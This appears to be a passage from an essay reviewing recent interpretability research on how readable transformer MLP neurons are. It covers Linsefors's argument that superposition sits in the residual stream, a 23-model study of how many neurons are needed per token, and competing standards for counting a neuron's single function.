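Neurons could be readable even if superposition is common, as long as the superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argued for this on 27 November in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks that a well-trained transformer working near its capacity compresses features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

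She argues that if features interfered with one another at every step of the computation, the errors would pile up. The model could use some of its capacity to correct them, but she doubts that this would be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. She also cites an experiment in which VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, and so no sign of extra parts packed into the neurons.

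Linsefors presents this as her current belief, based partly on toy models, and not as a measurement. If she is right, Cammarata's neurons would be readable, but the connections between them would be harder to read. This is because, as Turner and colleagues explain, two components that both use the crowded residual stream can appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. They call such connections interference weights. An earlier Anthropic study had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights between two well-labeled neurons could therefore find a circuit that the model doesn't use.

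### A test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed for each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

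| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Cammarata had said that better models are easier to interpret. These results support his claim when measured by the share of neurons that are active, but not by their number. A larger model also knows more, so having more active neurons doesn't show that they are tangled, though it does make a single prediction more work to trace. Neither figure measures whether the neurons have clear meanings, so the first part of the study doesn't fully support its title.

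inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% depends on what the researchers count. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it alone. Including it raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough.

In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective when the researchers examined only the tokens the router had sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers replaced the router with k-means, a standard way of grouping similar items, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The researchers haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because its router depends less on which token it receives.

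### Ways of counting jobs

By the end of November, three groups had found neurons in language models more usable than the results of 2023 suggested. They used different models and methods, so this much seems well supported. How many neurons have "one job" is a different matter, because the researchers had several ways of counting two responses as one:

| Neuron | Responses that look separate | Reason to count them as one job |
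|---|---|---|
| 4e:55 in InceptionV1 | Cat faces, car fronts | The inputs share a shape |
| The "iy" neuron | "diy", "do it yourself" | One response grew out of the other |
| The "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 | Password cracking, the Gospels | The effect on the output is the same |

Each reason is defensible. But a neuron that fails one standard can pass another, so the share of neurons counted as having one function will rise whenever researchers accept an additional standard. Random directions might also pass more often.

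Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated responses occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Counting only strong activations in the sets he examined most closely, he puts the share at about 97%, based on small samples. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, and included one mainly because early readers felt lost without it.

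He may be right for someone who wants to understand the general character of a network, but the number and a rule fixed in advance matter to anyone who wants to check the claim. A fair test would use several kinds of text and have people label neurons and random directions without knowing which were which. inneratom-ai announced a labeling study of the 90% claim but had not published it by early December. The V shape, the front-facing dogs and cars, the retrained InceptionV1 and the growth of neurons into neighbouring concepts also seem to rest on Goodfire's own work so far.

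Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. Even if the estimate holds and all but 2 to 4% of these poles are understood, between 65,000 and 130,000 remain unexplained. An auditor looking for one rare, harmful behaviour couldn't assume that it lies among the poles that are understood.
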